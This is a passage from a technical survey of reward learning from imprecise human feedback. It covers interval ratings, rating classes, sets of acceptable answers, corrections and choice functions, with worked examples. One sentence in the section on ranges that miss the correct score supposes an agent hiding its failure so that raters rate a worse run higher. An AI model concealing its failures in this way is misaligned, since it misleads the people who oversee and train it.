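Pukdee and colleagues prove a bound on the average absolute error of a function trained with the projection loss. They assume that every range contains the correct score, that all the functions the training could choose are $m$-Lipschitz, and that one of them gives every item its correct score. The set of functions must also be simple enough that its capacity to fit random noise shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of rated items. With probability at least $1-\delta$, and for any $\tau>0$,

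$$\mathrm{err}(f)\;\le\; W+\tau+\Gamma(\tau)\,\frac{D+M\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)}}{\sqrt{n}}$$

$W$ is the average width of the ranges after smoothness has narrowed them, and $D$ and $M$ are constants. The factor $\Gamma(\tau)$ is large if few items provide bounds within $\tau$ of the tightest ones. More ratings shrink the last term and allow a smaller $\tau$, but $W$ remains.

If no available function is exactly right, the bound gets looser. Let OPT be the average error of the best available function. With unlimited data, the bound approaches $W+\mathrm{OPT}+2\tau+2\,\mathrm{OPT}\,\Gamma(\tau)$, which is more than $W+3\,\mathrm{OPT}$ because $\Gamma(\tau)$ is at least 1. The projection loss can also be lower for a less accurate function. If an answer rated "4 to 7" has a true score of 7, a prediction of 4 has no loss but is off by 3 points, while a prediction of 7.5 has a loss of 0.5 but is off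 by only half a point. Making the functions smoother reduces $W$ but may increase OPT, so developers have to tune the smoothness on held-out data.

Cheng and colleagues' earlier guarantee is stronger but rests on stronger assumptions. It requires a "small ambiguity degree", a condition Cour and colleagues introduced for classification in 2011. The ambiguity degree is the largest probability that any particular wrong score falls inside an item's range along with the correct one. If it is below 1, enough independent ranges for the same item will eventually rule out every wrong score. Cheng and colleagues proved that keeping predictions inside the ranges recovers the correct function as the data grow, provided that this condition holds and that an exactly correct function exists.

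The motivating example for the condition is a form on which the computer proposes random ranges and the annotator only confirms whether the correct value is inside. This works for someone who can recognise the value but finds it hard to state. It wouldn't help the kettle rater, who can't say whether the score is between 3 and 6 without knowing the date of purchase. Ranges that raters choose for themselves can also violate the condition. If a rater always reports the correct score plus or minus 1.5, a score 1 point too high is in the range every time, so the ambiguity degree is 1.

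Pukdee and colleagues' main bound does not use the ambiguity degree. They also propose a relaxed version of it, the ambiguity radius, which is the smallest distance $r$ such that every score common to all of an item's possible ranges is within $r$ of the correct score. The radius is 0 whenever the old condition holds, and 1.5 for the rater just described. A small radius guarantees a small error even if the data don't determine the correct score.

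### Tests on simulated ranges

Pukdee and colleagues generated the ranges in these experiments instead of collecting them from people. They took five public datasets with known numerical targets, such as the strength of concrete and the price of houses, and created a range around each target. In the main test, they randomized each range's width and the target's position within it. The table gives the average absolute error on new items.

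| Dataset | Projection loss | Unconstrained minmax | Final network fitted to the average of five others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.52 |
| Airfoil | 2.46 | 2.65 | 2.42 |
| Concrete | 5.75 | 7.34 | 5.43 |
| Housing | 5.17 | 6.88 | 5.05 |
| Power plant | 3.40 | 3.47 | 3.33 |

The housing targets ran from 7 to 118 and the average range was about 60 wide, so errors near 5 are small. Such small errors are possible because the ranges were random, so those of similar houses overlap mainly near the correct price. Networks with a smoothness constraint did significantly better than ordinary ones on 14 of 18 further datasets.

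The best method depended on where in the range the correct value lay. Minmax outperformed the other methods when the value was usually between about 30% and 70% of the way across. The other methods did best when it was often near either end, with both ends equally common, and all methods did worse when it was always near the same end. These results favour the projection loss for the kettle rater, whose "4 to 8" means "4 or 8", provided the dataset contains enough of both valid and expired guarantees.

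### The reward set

The term $W$ reflects a limit on what the ratings can reveal. If ten thousand raters assess the kettle advice without seeing the receipt, they may all answer "4 to 8", and the last rating adds nothing to the first. Statisticians call a quantity partially identified if even unlimited data of a given kind would narrow it only to a set. For interval ratings, the result is the reward set, which contains every available function that agrees with all the ranges:

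$$\mathcal{R}=\{f:\; l_i\le f(x_i)\le u_i\ \text{ for every rated item } i\}$$

When further ratings of the same kind no longer shrink this set, the developer needs different evidence, such as the receipt or a direct comparison of two answers.

The reward set contains more information than a separate range for each answer. In the kettle example, the two similar replies had narrowed ranges of "5 to 7" and "6 to 8", which would allow the second reply to be up to 3 points better. But every function in the set keeps the two scores within 1 point of each other. A developer who stores only the ranges loses this constraint, which matters for planning with a reward set.

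If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, linear programming can find the lowest and highest scores that the set allows for any answer. Neural networks require an approximation. Pukdee and colleagues trained ten networks from different random starting points and recorded their lowest and highest predictions for each item. These estimated ranges were much narrower than the original ones, and narrowed further as the smoothness constraint tightened. But networks trained in the same way may all miss the extreme members of the set, so the estimate can make the data look more conclusive than they are.

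### Optimistic and pessimistic fitting

The projection loss is optimistic because it compares each prediction with the closest score in the range. Hüllermeier defends this choice by arguing that a model's assumptions can help identify which scores in the ranges are more plausible, which is the idea of data disambiguation. The general approach is called superset learning because each label is a set that contains the correct score.

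For example, suppose a reward model adds the same number of points for each safety check mentioned in a reply. A rater gives "1 to 3" to a reply with no checks, exactly 4 to a reply with one, and "3 to 7" to a reply with two. The model can fit all three ratings only if each check adds between 1 and 3 points, so the reply with two checks must score at least 5. Least-squares regression on the midpoints gives the reply with one check 3.67, although the rater scored it exactly 4.

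Hüllermeier contrasts this with keeping every model that results from some choice of scores within the ranges. That approach would also accept the scores 3, 4 and 3, and fit a flat line to them. He objects that it treats this poor fit as no less plausible than a perfect one. But his argument depends on the straight-line assumption being right, and he acknowledges that the method takes it for granted. If the second check adds nothing, optimistic fitting will still raise the last reply's score to at least 5.

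*Credal Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) applies the same loss to credal sets of labels, and training then implicitly selects one distribution from each set. The paper notes that the loss is convex for the sets it uses, which makes it practical to minimise. The loss can be non-convex for other sets. Suppose a rater can't say which of two answers is better, so the comparison could go either way. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the optimistic penalty is 0.69 if the reward model scores the answers equally and 0.13 if it puts either one 2 points ahead, so confidently favouring either answer lowers the penalty. The pessimistic penalty rises from 0.69 for equal scores to 2.13 for a 2-point lead, so pessimistic fitting pulls the two scores together.

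*Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) proposes a pessimistic loss for labels that are slightly uncertain. Suppose a rater labels an answer "good", and the developer allows up to a 10% probability that it is "neutral" or "bad". If the model predicts 90% good, 9% neutral and 1% bad, the optimistic loss is zero. The pessimistic loss assigns the whole 10% to "bad", the label with the lowest predicted probability, and comes to 0.56. If the model instead predicted 5% each for "neutral" and "bad", the pessimistic loss would fall to 0.39. Training with this loss therefore discourages the model from giving any of the allowed labels a very low probability.

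Fitting a reward model pessimistically does not make its scores cautious. The minmax method predicts 5 both for an answer rated "0 to 10" and for one rated exactly 5, so a policy trained on those predictions would treat the two answers as equally safe. A developer who wants the policy to avoid the answer with the vague rating has to keep the lower bound.

Thierry Denœux proposed a likelihood-based alternative to both approaches. It treats scores as varying randomly around the prediction and computes the probability that a score falls inside the range. If the variation is normal with a standard deviation of 1, a score between 4 and 7 has a probability of 87% for a prediction of 5.5, 82% for 5 and 50% for 4. The method therefore favours the middle of the range, but less strictly than minmax does.

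### Rating classes as intervals

A label such as "bad", "neutral" or "good" also stands for a range of scores, but the rater never states where one class ends and the next begins. White, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, estimate these boundaries while fitting the reward. Raters watch one run of an agent at a time and assign it to a class. The reward model adds up its predicted rewards over the run, and the method rescales the totals so that the lowest in the dataset is 0 and the highest is 1. For a run with a rescaled return $R$, the probability of class $i$ is

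$$Q_i(R)=\frac{e^{-k(R-B_i)(R-B_{i+1})}}{\sum_j e^{-k(R-B_j)(R-B_{j+1})}}$$

Here $B_i$ and $B_{i+1}$ are the class boundaries, and a larger $k$ means that raters apply the classes more consistently. The product $(R-B_i)(R-B_{i+1})$ is negative only when $R$ lies between the two boundaries, so the class that contains $R$ is the most probable. Training minimises the negative log probability of the class the rater chose.

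The method sets the boundaries from the proportions of the labels. If a rater calls four of ten runs bad, four neutral and two good, the first boundary lies halfway between the fourth and fifth lowest predicted returns, and the second halfway between the eighth and ninth. Suppose these boundaries are 0.4 and 0.8, and $k$ is 10. A run with a predicted return of 0.5 then has a 62% probability of being neutral, 28% of being bad and 10% of being good. The method takes one label per run, but a rater who hesitates between "bad" and "neutral" could tick both, and the loss could use their combined probability of 90%.

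With simulated ratings, White and colleagues' method could outperform learning from comparisons, but the best number of classes varied. Five or six classes worked well for a walking robot, while two or three were better for a four-legged one. In their studies with people, ratings could also give better results than comparisons, and participants found rating less demanding, less discouraging and less frustrating.

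Several later methods changed the loss. *Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Rose, White and colleagues, 2025) bases the class probability on the distance from the class midpoint, replacing the product in the exponent with $(R-\frac{B_i+B_{i+1}}{2})^2$. The two expressions differ only by the square of half the class's width, but this changes the point at which one class becomes more likely than the next. In the example above, "good" becomes more likely than "neutral" at 0.75, halfway between the class midpoints, even though the boundary is 0.8. In simulations on one robot, the new formula was more stable when the researchers changed the boundaries used to generate the ratings.

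In *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings*, Wu, White and colleagues (2025) add a regression term that turns each rating into a target number, and learn the balance between regression and classification during training. Their method outperformed the original on six simulated tasks, again with simulated ratings, but each class now stands for a single value rather than an interval. *Human-Inspired Multi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps the learned reward and also pushes the policy away from runs in every class except the highest, most strongly from those in the lowest.

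In *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback*, Elahi, Oguchienti and colleagues (2025) use the expected rating as the reward, which assumes that the rating classes are equally spaced. Their algorithm adds a bonus for uncertainty in the reward estimate, which leads the agent to try unfamiliar behaviour. They prove that its average loss per run relative to the best policy shrinks towards zero, but the proof requires known environment dynamics and the experiments are small grid-world simulations.

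### Keeping only the order

White and colleagues' formula has a side effect. In the example, the probability of "neutral" is highest near the middle of its class, at 67% for a return of 0.6. The probability of "bad" is 83% at the midpoint of its class and rises to 96% at a return of 0. Training therefore pushes runs with the same label towards the same return, though the label gives no reason to think they are equally good. Kharyal and colleagues prove that this can exclude the rater's true reward function even when every rating is correct. (Their proof describes a pull towards the midpoint of every class, but in the lowest and highest classes the pull is towards the end of the scale.)

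Their own method, R4, needs no boundaries. It samples one run from each class, ranks the runs by predicted return, and penalises the squared difference between each run's rank and its class. If runs from classes 1, 2 and 0 receive ranks 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 0.67. Ranks change in jumps, so training uses a smooth approximation of them.

Kharyal and colleagues define the reward set for rating classes as all available functions that give every higher-rated run a higher return than every lower-rated one. They prove that, if the ratings contain no errors and the true reward function is available, the functions that minimise their loss are exactly this set. Training still returns only one member of the set, and which one depends on the starting point and the optimiser rather than the ratings.

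In a human study of R4, eight people rated clips of a robot arm, a hopping robot or both. Each person chose how many classes to use, and their choices ranged from 4 to 12. Agents trained on 100 ratings from one person reached an average return of −27.7 on the arm task with R4, against −44.6 with White and colleagues' method. On the hopping task, the average returns were 1,410 and 724. Participants reported a low workload, averaging about 2 on a 1-to-7 scale. The sample was small, and seven of the eight had a background in computing. Participants could also skip clips they were unsure about, so the study does not show how the method handles doubtful ratings.

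Keeping only the order of the ratings discards information that may be needed to compare options with uncertain outcomes. Suppose a bad outcome is worth 0 and a good one 10. A neutral outcome could be worth 5 or 9 without changing any label. A 60% chance of the good outcome and a 40% chance of the bad one is worth 6 on average, which is better than a certain neutral outcome worth 5 but worse than one worth 9. Numerical ranges can settle such choices when they are narrow enough.

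### Ranges that miss the correct score

Raters tend to understate their uncertainty, so some ranges will not contain the correct score. Pukdee and colleagues leave this case to future work, but the losses are easy to calculate for the panel in which five raters said "6 to 8", three said "2 to 8" and two said "4 to 5". No score lies in all ten ranges, so the strict reward set is empty. The projection loss still has a minimum at 6, which misses the two "4 to 5" ranges by 1 point each. A lower score would be closer to those two ranges but would miss the five "6 to 8" ranges. With squared distances, the minimum shifts to 5.7 because squaring gives large misses more influence.

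The likelihood method is more sensitive than the projection method to overconfident raters. Hüllermeier shows that the likelihood loss becomes steeper as a range gets narrower, while the projection loss rises at the same rate outside every range. A rater who reports a very narrow range in the wrong place can therefore distort the likelihood fit more.

When a rater gives nested ranges, the loss can account for their different reliability. If the rating is "probably 6 to 7, and surely 4 to 8", where "probably" means 70% confidence, Hüllermeier's approach averages the two projection losses, with a weight of 0.7 on the narrow range and 0.3 on the wide one. A prediction of 5 has a loss of 0.7, and a prediction of 3 has a loss of 2.4.

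Developers can also loosen the reward set by keeping every function whose average projection loss is below some tolerance. For the panel, a tolerance of 0.3 points keeps scores from about 5.7 to 6.5. The right tolerance depends on how often the raters' intervals miss the correct score, which the developer can estimate only from items with known correct scores.

Widening every range is simpler, but it can make the model worse if the original ranges were right. Pukdee and colleagues extended each simulated range by half its width on both sides. Unconstrained minmax barely changed, because the midpoints stayed the same, and it then did better than the projection loss and the methods built on it. Padding by raters who want to be safe would have a similar effect.

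None of these remedies corrects an error that all the raters share. Kharyal and colleagues show that their ranking loss can still recover the right order despite random mistakes, as long as better runs receive higher ratings on average. If raters consistently rate a worse run higher, for instance because the agent has hidden its failure, the loss will favour the wrong order however many ratings they give.

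## Learning from sets of acceptable answers

Many questions have several right answers, and an assistant needs to give only one. For example, a user whose broken kettle is still under guarantee could post it back or take it to the shop. A rater may mark both answers as acceptable and "rewire it yourself" as unacceptable. If the learner treats the rating as a set of acceptable answers, it can give either answer in the set.

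Raman, Subedi and Tewari (2023), in *Online Learning with Set-valued Feedback*, study the following protocol. In each round an item $x_t$ arrives, the learner gives one answer $\hat y_t$, and the rater reveals the set $S_t$ of acceptable answers. The learner makes a mistake if its answer is outside the set. This implies a reward with only two values:

$$r(x,y)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } y\in S(x)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

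The reward is 1 for every answer in the set and 0 for every answer outside it, so it doesn't capture differences in quality within either group. If a rater accepts every answer that deserves at least 6 out of 10, an adequate answer (6) and an excellent one (10) both get a reward of 1, while a slightly weak answer (5) and a dangerous one (0) both get a reward of 0.

The protocol also covers tasks in which the rater and the learner use different formats. If the learner ranks three search results and the rater marks two of them as relevant, both rankings that put those two on top are acceptable. If the learner predicts a number and the rater gives an interval, any number in the interval is acceptable.

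### The fewest mistakes a learner can guarantee

The learner starts with a class of hypotheses, each of which gives one answer to every item. At least one of them is assumed to give an acceptable answer every time. The theory concerns the maximum number of mistakes the learner can make on any sequence of items and sets that satisfies this assumption.

The Set Littlestone dimension is the largest number of rounds in which the opponent can force the learner to be wrong every time. In each round, the opponent picks an item, waits for the learner's answer, and reveals a set of acceptable answers that excludes that answer. Raman and colleagues prove that this dimension equals the lowest limit on mistakes that a deterministic learner can guarantee. If every set has one member, the dimension reduces to the Littlestone dimension, a standard measure from 1987.

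In one of their examples, the possible answers are the numbers 1 to 6, and the acceptable set is {1, 4, 5}, {2, 5, 6} or {3, 4, 6}. The three hypotheses are "always 1", "always 2" and "always 3". Every answer is missing from at least one set, so the opponent can force a mistake in the first round. But each set contains only one hypothesis's answer, so the learner can safely copy that hypothesis from then on, and the dimension is 1.

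### When random answers help

A learner that picks 4, 5 or 6 at random in the first round has a one-third chance of being wrong, provided the opponent has to fix the set before seeing the draw. In other problems, the advantage of randomness is unlimited. Suppose the answer can be any whole number, every acceptable set contains all the numbers except one, and each hypothesis gives its own fixed number in every round. The opponent can predict a deterministic learner's answer and exclude it every time. After $T$ rounds the learner has made $T$ mistakes, while infinitely many hypotheses have made none. A learner that draws a number from 1 to $T$ at random is wrong with probability at most $1/T$ in each round, so its expected total number of mistakes is at most one.

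With finitely many answers, the advantage of randomizing is limited but can be large. If there are 1,000 possible answers, the opponent can force a deterministic learner to make 999 mistakes, while a learner that picks at random from the answers not yet excluded makes at most about 6.5 mistakes in expectation.

Raman and colleagues relate this gap between deterministic and randomised learners to the Helly number of the family of possible sets. This is the smallest number $p$ such that any collection of the sets with no common member contains $p$ or fewer sets with no common member. Closed intervals have a Helly number of 2, because any collection with no common point includes two that do not overlap. If the Helly number is finite, a deterministic learner can learn every problem that a randomised one can. For intervals, randomness can at most halve the worst-case number of mistakes.

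Raman and colleagues left open whether a finite Helly number was necessary for this equivalence. *Partial Feedback Online Learning* (Shao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) shows that it is not, because the equivalence also holds under a condition on how the possible sets nest inside one another, even when the Helly number is infinite.

### What the rater has to reveal

Marking every acceptable answer is a lot of work, and for open-ended questions it is impossible. In *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers*, Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David (2026) compare three kinds of feedback: the whole set of acceptable answers, one acceptable answer, and one acceptable answer plus whether the learner's own answer was acceptable. They note that training data for language models usually pairs each prompt with one demonstrated answer. Users may later say whether a generated answer was acceptable.

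Each hypothesis now specifies a set of acceptable answers for every item. If one of $n$ hypotheses is exactly right, the learner can limit its mistakes to $\log_2 n$ with any of the three kinds of feedback. With 1,000 hypotheses, that is at most 9 mistakes. The bound is surprising when the learner sees only one acceptable answer, because it often can't tell whether its own answer was wrong.

Joshi and colleagues first proved the bound for this case, using weights. In a simple version of the argument, every hypothesis starts with a weight of 1, and the learner gives the answer for which the hypotheses that accept it have the largest total weight. It then drops every hypothesis that rejects the answer the rater revealed, and doubles the weight of each remaining hypothesis that rejects the learner's answer. The doubling adds no more weight than the learner removed, because the hypotheses that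 accepted its answer had at least as much total weight as those that accepted the revealed one. The total therefore never exceeds $n$. The correct hypothesis doubles in weight with every mistake, so the learner makes at most $\log_2 n$ mistakes.

The exact number of mistakes depends on a separate version of the Littlestone dimension for each kind of feedback. For the case where no hypothesis is exactly right, Pour and colleagues measure regret, which is the learner's number of mistakes minus the number of rounds in which the best hypothesis specified the wrong set. In the table, $D$ is the dimension for the given kind of feedback, $K$ is the number of possible answers, and the bounds with square roots omit constant factors.

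| The rater reveals | Mistakes if one of $n$ hypotheses is exactly right | Regret after $T$ rounds otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| The whole set | At most $\log_2 n$ | At most $\sqrt{D\,T\log T}$, and constant for some classes |
| One acceptable answer, and whether the learner's was acceptable | At most $\log_2 n$ | At most $\sqrt{D\,K\,T\log T}$ |
| One acceptable answer | At most $\log_2 n$ | Can grow in proportion to $T$ |

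Even a class of three hypotheses shows the difference. One item has three possible answers, and each hypothesis rejects a different one. If the learner sees the whole set of acceptable answers, its regret never exceeds $\log_2 3$, or about 1.6. If it sees only one acceptable answer, its worst-case regret is at least $T/9$, or 100 extra mistakes in 900 rounds.

Pour and colleagues leave out a fourth kind of feedback, in which the learner finds out only whether its answer was acceptable. If just one of $K$ answers is acceptable, a deterministic learner may make $K-1$ mistakes on a single question. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down on free text is feedback of this kind, and $K$ is then enormous. Such feedback can still be useful for a language model that already gives acceptable answers fairly often. If one in five of its answers is acceptable, the model needs five independent attempts on average to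 find one.

### One revealed answer and many possible explanations

Shao and colleagues also study learners that see only one acceptable answer, but each of their hypotheses gives a single answer, and the acceptable set consists of the answers given by an unknown group of hypotheses. For instance, someone labelling a photo could name the largest object, the nearest one or the one in the centre, and the record contains only one annotator's choice.

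The usual method of elimination fails here. If the hypotheses are "always 0" and "always 1", seeing a 0 does not rule out "always 1", since both answers may be acceptable. Shao and colleagues therefore track groups of hypotheses and eliminate a group when none of its members would have given the revealed answer. For a finite class, they prove a mistake bound that they describe as loose. With ten hypotheses, it is 637. The weighting argument gives a much tighter bound if it treats each group as one set-valued hypothesis. Ten hypotheses form 1,023 groups, so the learner makes at most 9 mistakes.

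The guarantee no longer holds if no fixed group explains all the sets, even when one hypothesis is always acceptable. Shao and colleagues prove that regret can then grow in proportion to the number of rounds with only two hypotheses. Suppose the hypotheses are "always repair" and "always refund", and the rater flips a coin each round to decide which one to reveal. Either a repair is always acceptable and a refund is acceptable only when the rater reveals it, or the reverse. The learner sees the same coin flips in both cases, so in at least one of them it will be wrong, on average, in at least a quarter of the rounds.

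Developers who train on demonstrations may find that no single hypothesis fits raters with different standards. More demonstrations of the same kind would not necessarily help, but telling the learner whether its own answers were acceptable restores a useful guarantee, at least when the number of possible answers is manageable.

Joshi and colleagues show that when demonstrations do fit a hypothesis, the probability of an unacceptable answer after $m$ demonstrations is at most proportional to $\log n/m$. If the system may give three answers and needs only one to be acceptable, the bound halves. *Stringological sequence prediction II* (2026) uses the same one-answer feedback, under the name "multivalued online learning", to build a predictor for sequences.

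### Predicting a set from single choices

Some systems have to offer a set of answers themselves. Kosoy (2025), in *Ambiguous Online Learning*, gives the example of a messaging app that suggests emojis and then sees which one the user chose. If $\alpha$ is the set of suggestions, $y$ the user's choice and $h^*(x)$ the true set of appropriate emojis, the prediction succeeds when

$$y\in\alpha\subseteq h^*(x)$$

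Leaving out the emoji the user chooses is an overconfidence mistake, and including an inappropriate one is an underconfidence mistake. The app may never discover an underconfidence mistake, because a user who ignores an emoji may simply have preferred another.

Kosoy proves that, depending on the class of hypotheses, the smallest number of mistakes a learner can guarantee over $N$ rounds can only stay constant, grow roughly as $\sqrt N$, or equal $N$.

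A shop's policy on faulty goods illustrates the middle case. An assistant predicts which remedies the shop allows for each product, then sees which one the staff gave. The shop allows both repairs and refunds, except for one unknown product that it only repairs. An assistant that always predicts both remedies is wrong whenever that product comes up, and never finds out that it was wrong. One that predicts only repairs is wrong whenever the staff give a refund.

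A better strategy over 10,000 rounds is to predict both remedies for a product until it has come up 100 times without a refund, then predict only repairs until a refund occurs. The assistant makes at most 100 mistakes on the special product. It makes at most one mistake on any other product, and only after that product has come up 100 times. At most 100 products can come up that often in 10,000 rounds, so the assistant makes at most 200 mistakes in total.

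Predicting a set in this way can be much harder than giving one acceptable answer. With 1,000 hypotheses, the learner can make up to 999 mistakes instead of 9. Kosoy's results require one hypothesis to be exactly right. Extending them to noisy choices, or to hypotheses that predict sets of probability distributions, remains an open problem.

### Sets inferred from corrections

A person can also define a set without listing its members. In robotics, a teacher may watch a robot and correct it when it is about to make a mistake. Behaviour cloning, the standard way to learn from these corrections, trains the robot to copy the teacher's action exactly, so the robot can also learn the teacher's small errors, especially if its model is flexible.

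Contrastive policy Learning from Interactive Corrections (CLIC), a method from 2025, trains on a set of desired actions. According to *Set-Supervised Diffusion Policy* (2026), CLIC builds the set from two actions, the robot's own and the teacher's correction. The set contains actions consistent with the correction, and the distance between the two actions determines the set's size.

For example, suppose the desired set extends on either side of the teacher's action by 80% of the distance between the robot's action and the teacher's. If the robot moves its gripper to 0 cm and the teacher corrects this to 10 cm, the set runs from 2 to 18 cm. If the robot later moves to 12 cm in the same situation and the teacher corrects this to 9 cm, the new set runs from 6.6 to 11.4 cm. Large corrections therefore give only a rough direction, but the target becomes more precise as the corrections get smaller.

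CLIC trains the policy to choose actions from the desired set rather than match the teacher's action exactly. Different corrections in the same situation rule out different actions, so training on all of them narrows the choice. The desired set provably converges to the best action or actions. In simulations and on real robots, CLIC had advantages over existing methods. One was stable training of energy-based models, which score every possible action and tend to overfit noisy data.

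CLIC assumes only that part of each set contains good actions, so each set is closer to a pair of bounds on where the good actions lie than to a set of acceptable actions in the strict sense. A robot that stopped learning as soon as its action fell between 2 and 18 cm might still be doing badly. *Set-Supervised Diffusion Policy* applies the same idea to diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually removing noise, and to short sequences of actions instead of single ones.

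### The alignment dimension

Unlike the learners in the online protocols, language models start with a policy that often gives acceptable answers. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, ask when a learner can use such a policy to find acceptable answers reliably. The reference policy generates $k$ answers to each training prompt, and a rater marks the acceptable ones. For a new prompt, the unchanged policy generates another $k$ answers, and the learner must pick an acceptable one.

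The true reward function is unknown but belongs to a known class of functions that either accept or reject each answer. Whether the learner can succeed depends on the alignment dimension of this class, which is defined using pairs of answers. Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, and different pairs may share a prompt. The class shatters $d$ pairs if, for each of the $2^d$ ways to choose one winner per pair, it contains a reward function that accepts all the winners and rejects all the losers. The alignment dimension is the largest $d$ for which the class shatters some $d$ pairs.

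Hanneke and colleagues prove that the learner can reach any desired level of reliability if and only if this dimension is finite. Suppose the reference policy gives an acceptable answer with probability at least $\gamma$, and the learner may pick an unacceptable one with probability at most $\epsilon$. It is then enough to generate

$$k\geq\frac{1}{\gamma}\ln\frac{2}{\epsilon}$$

answers per prompt. If one answer in five is acceptable and the learner may fail 5% of the time, 19 answers are enough. The number of training prompts needed grows roughly in proportion to $k^2d/\epsilon$.

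One method learns to compare two answers when one is acceptable and the other is not. For a new prompt, it compares every pair of candidates and picks the one with the most wins. If four of ten candidates are acceptable and the method correctly compares them with the unacceptable ones, each acceptable answer beats all six unacceptable answers, while an unacceptable answer can beat only the other five. The pick is therefore acceptable regardless of how the comparisons between acceptable answers turn out.

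Comparing candidates can succeed where a reward model fitted in advance fails. Suppose each customer accepts replies up to a length that varies unpredictably between customers. A model that only accepts or rejects replies cannot predict a new customer's limit. But if at least one candidate is acceptable, the shortest one must be. The alignment dimension of this class is 0, so the learner needs no ratings.

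Pessimism also works for the reply lengths. A pessimistic learner starts from the reward set, keeps the functions that accept at least one of the candidates, and picks an answer that all of them accept. Sometimes no such answer exists. Suppose answer A is acceptable for every prompt except possibly one unknown prompt, where B is acceptable instead. For a new prompt, some of the remaining functions accept only A and others accept only B, so the pessimistic learner cannot choose, even though A is acceptable for nearly every prompt and the alignment dimension is only 1.

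The theorem assumes that the true reward function is in the class and that rewards are 0 or 1. These assumptions suit mathematics and programming tasks where a program can check the answer. Hanneke and colleagues leave numerical rewards for future work. Their own example suggests why such rewards matter, since a reward model that scored shorter replies higher would solve the length problem without any comparisons.

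### What "good enough" leaves out

Training on sets of acceptable answers does not teach a policy to prefer the best answer in each set. Suppose a reference policy gives an excellent answer 10% of the time, an adequate one 40% and an unacceptable one 50%. If acceptable answers earn a reward of 1 and unacceptable ones earn 0, the usual RLHF objective with $\beta=0.25$ reduces the share of unacceptable answers to about 2%. But adequate answers remain four times as common as excellent ones, because both earn the same reward.

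As with ordered rating classes, the loss is more serious when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a rater accepts anything worth at least 6. One piece of advice is certain to be worth 6, while another is worth 10 with probability 0.9 and 5 with probability 0.1. The first is always acceptable and the second only 90% of the time, so a policy trained on acceptability gives the first, even though the second has a higher expected utility (9.5 against 6).

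Recording which answers raters accept, instead of a score for each answer, sometimes loses little information. A program either passes its tests or fails them, and if raters can't reliably distinguish between good answers, finer scores may add mostly noise. When raters have different standards, their sets can also preserve some information about how good each answer is. For example, if the lowest score that raters accept is spread evenly between 0 and 10, about 60% of them will accept an answer worth 6 and 80% will accept one worth 8. If all raters have the same standard, the sets show only which answers meet it.

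A developer can learn more by asking for two sets, one of good enough answers and one of excellent answers, or by asking raters to compare a few of the answers they accepted. Raters can also use two sets to record doubt. The kettle rater could mark "send it back" as possibly acceptable, because whether it is acceptable depends on the guarantee, and "ask when the user bought it" as certainly acceptable. The reward is then between 0 and 1 for the first answer and exactly 1 for the second.

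## Learning several utilities from choices without a single winner

A developer can also learn which acceptable answers are better by asking a rater to drop any answer on a menu that is worse than another one there. The rater may still keep several. For example, if posting a faulty kettle back is the cheapest remedy and buying a new one is the fastest, a rater who has no view on how much speed is worth will keep both. A reward model can represent this choice with one utility for cost and another for speed, but not with a single score for each answer.

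### Choice functions

A choice function $C$ takes a menu $A$ and returns $C(A)$, the options a person keeps. The person must keep at least one option but doesn't have to say which kept option beats a given dropped one.

Benavoli and Azzimonti (2024), in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, explain that a person who keeps two options may be indifferent between them or unable to compare them. A small improvement to one option can reveal which it is. If the rater is indifferent between posting the kettle back and buying a new one, a small discount on the new kettle should settle the choice, so a rater who notices the discount and still keeps both was not indifferent.

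Benavoli and colleagues give two mechanisms by which someone with several utilities $\nu_1,\dots,\nu_d$ could choose. The first keeps every option that no other option beats on all the utilities:

$$C(A)=\{z\in A:\ \text{no } y\in A \text{ has } \nu_k(y)>\nu_k(z) \text{ for every } k\}$$

The second keeps every option that is the best on at least one utility:

$$C(A)=\bigcup_{k=1}^{d}\arg\max_{z\in A}\nu_k(z)$$

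For example, suppose a rater judges four remedies by cost and speed.

| Remedy | Cost | Speed | First mechanism | Second mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post it back for a free repair | 8 | 4 | Keep | Keep |
| Take it to a local repairer | 6 | 7 | Keep | Drop |
| Buy a new kettle | 3 | 9 | Keep | Keep |
| Rewire it at home | 5 | 3 | Drop | Drop |

The second mechanism drops the local repairer, although this remedy has the highest average score. The first mechanism never drops a good compromise in this way, but it usually leaves more options on the menu. (When the utilities stand for different possible facts, the first mechanism is the decision rule called maximality.)

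The two mechanisms agree on every menu of two options, so a developer needs larger menus to tell which one a rater uses. Under both, a rater keeps the local repairer when the only alternative is posting the kettle back, because the repairer is faster, and when the only alternative is buying a new one, because the repairer is cheaper. A rater who then drops the repairer from a menu of all three is not using the first mechanism.

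The economist Hervé Moulin gave the general test in 1985. A choice function fits the first mechanism, for some set of utilities, exactly when it obeys three rules. First, a person who keeps an option still keeps it when other options are removed from the menu. Second, a person who keeps an option from each of two menus also keeps it when the menus are combined. Third, removing dropped options from a menu never causes the person to keep another option they had dropped. The second mechanism requires only the first and third rules.

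Both mechanisms also let a rater judge a long menu in batches. Choosing from one batch and then comparing the chosen items with those not yet judged gives the same result as judging the whole menu at once.

### From menus to utilities

Each training example is a menu and the options the rater kept from it. In Benavoli and colleagues' example, every option is a number that encodes an action, and a simulated person has two utilities that the learner can't see.

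| Option | First utility | Second utility |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 7.25 | 1.79 |
| 5.2 | 9.10 | 8.88 |
| 6.8 | 9.47 | 3.05 |

When the person is offered 2.8 and 6.8, they keep only 6.8, which is better on both utilities. When they are offered 5.2 and 6.8, they keep both, because 6.8 is slightly better on the first utility and 5.2 is much better on the second.

The learner starts with a prior, which describes how plausible each possible utility function is before the learner has seen any choices. Each utility has a separate Gaussian process as its prior, a probability distribution over functions under which the values at any finite list of options follow a joint normal distribution. A kernel function sets the correlations so that similar options tend to have similar utilities. With a common kernel and a length scale of 1, the correlation is 0.61 between the utilities of options 5 and 6, but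 only 0.01 between those of options 5 and 8.

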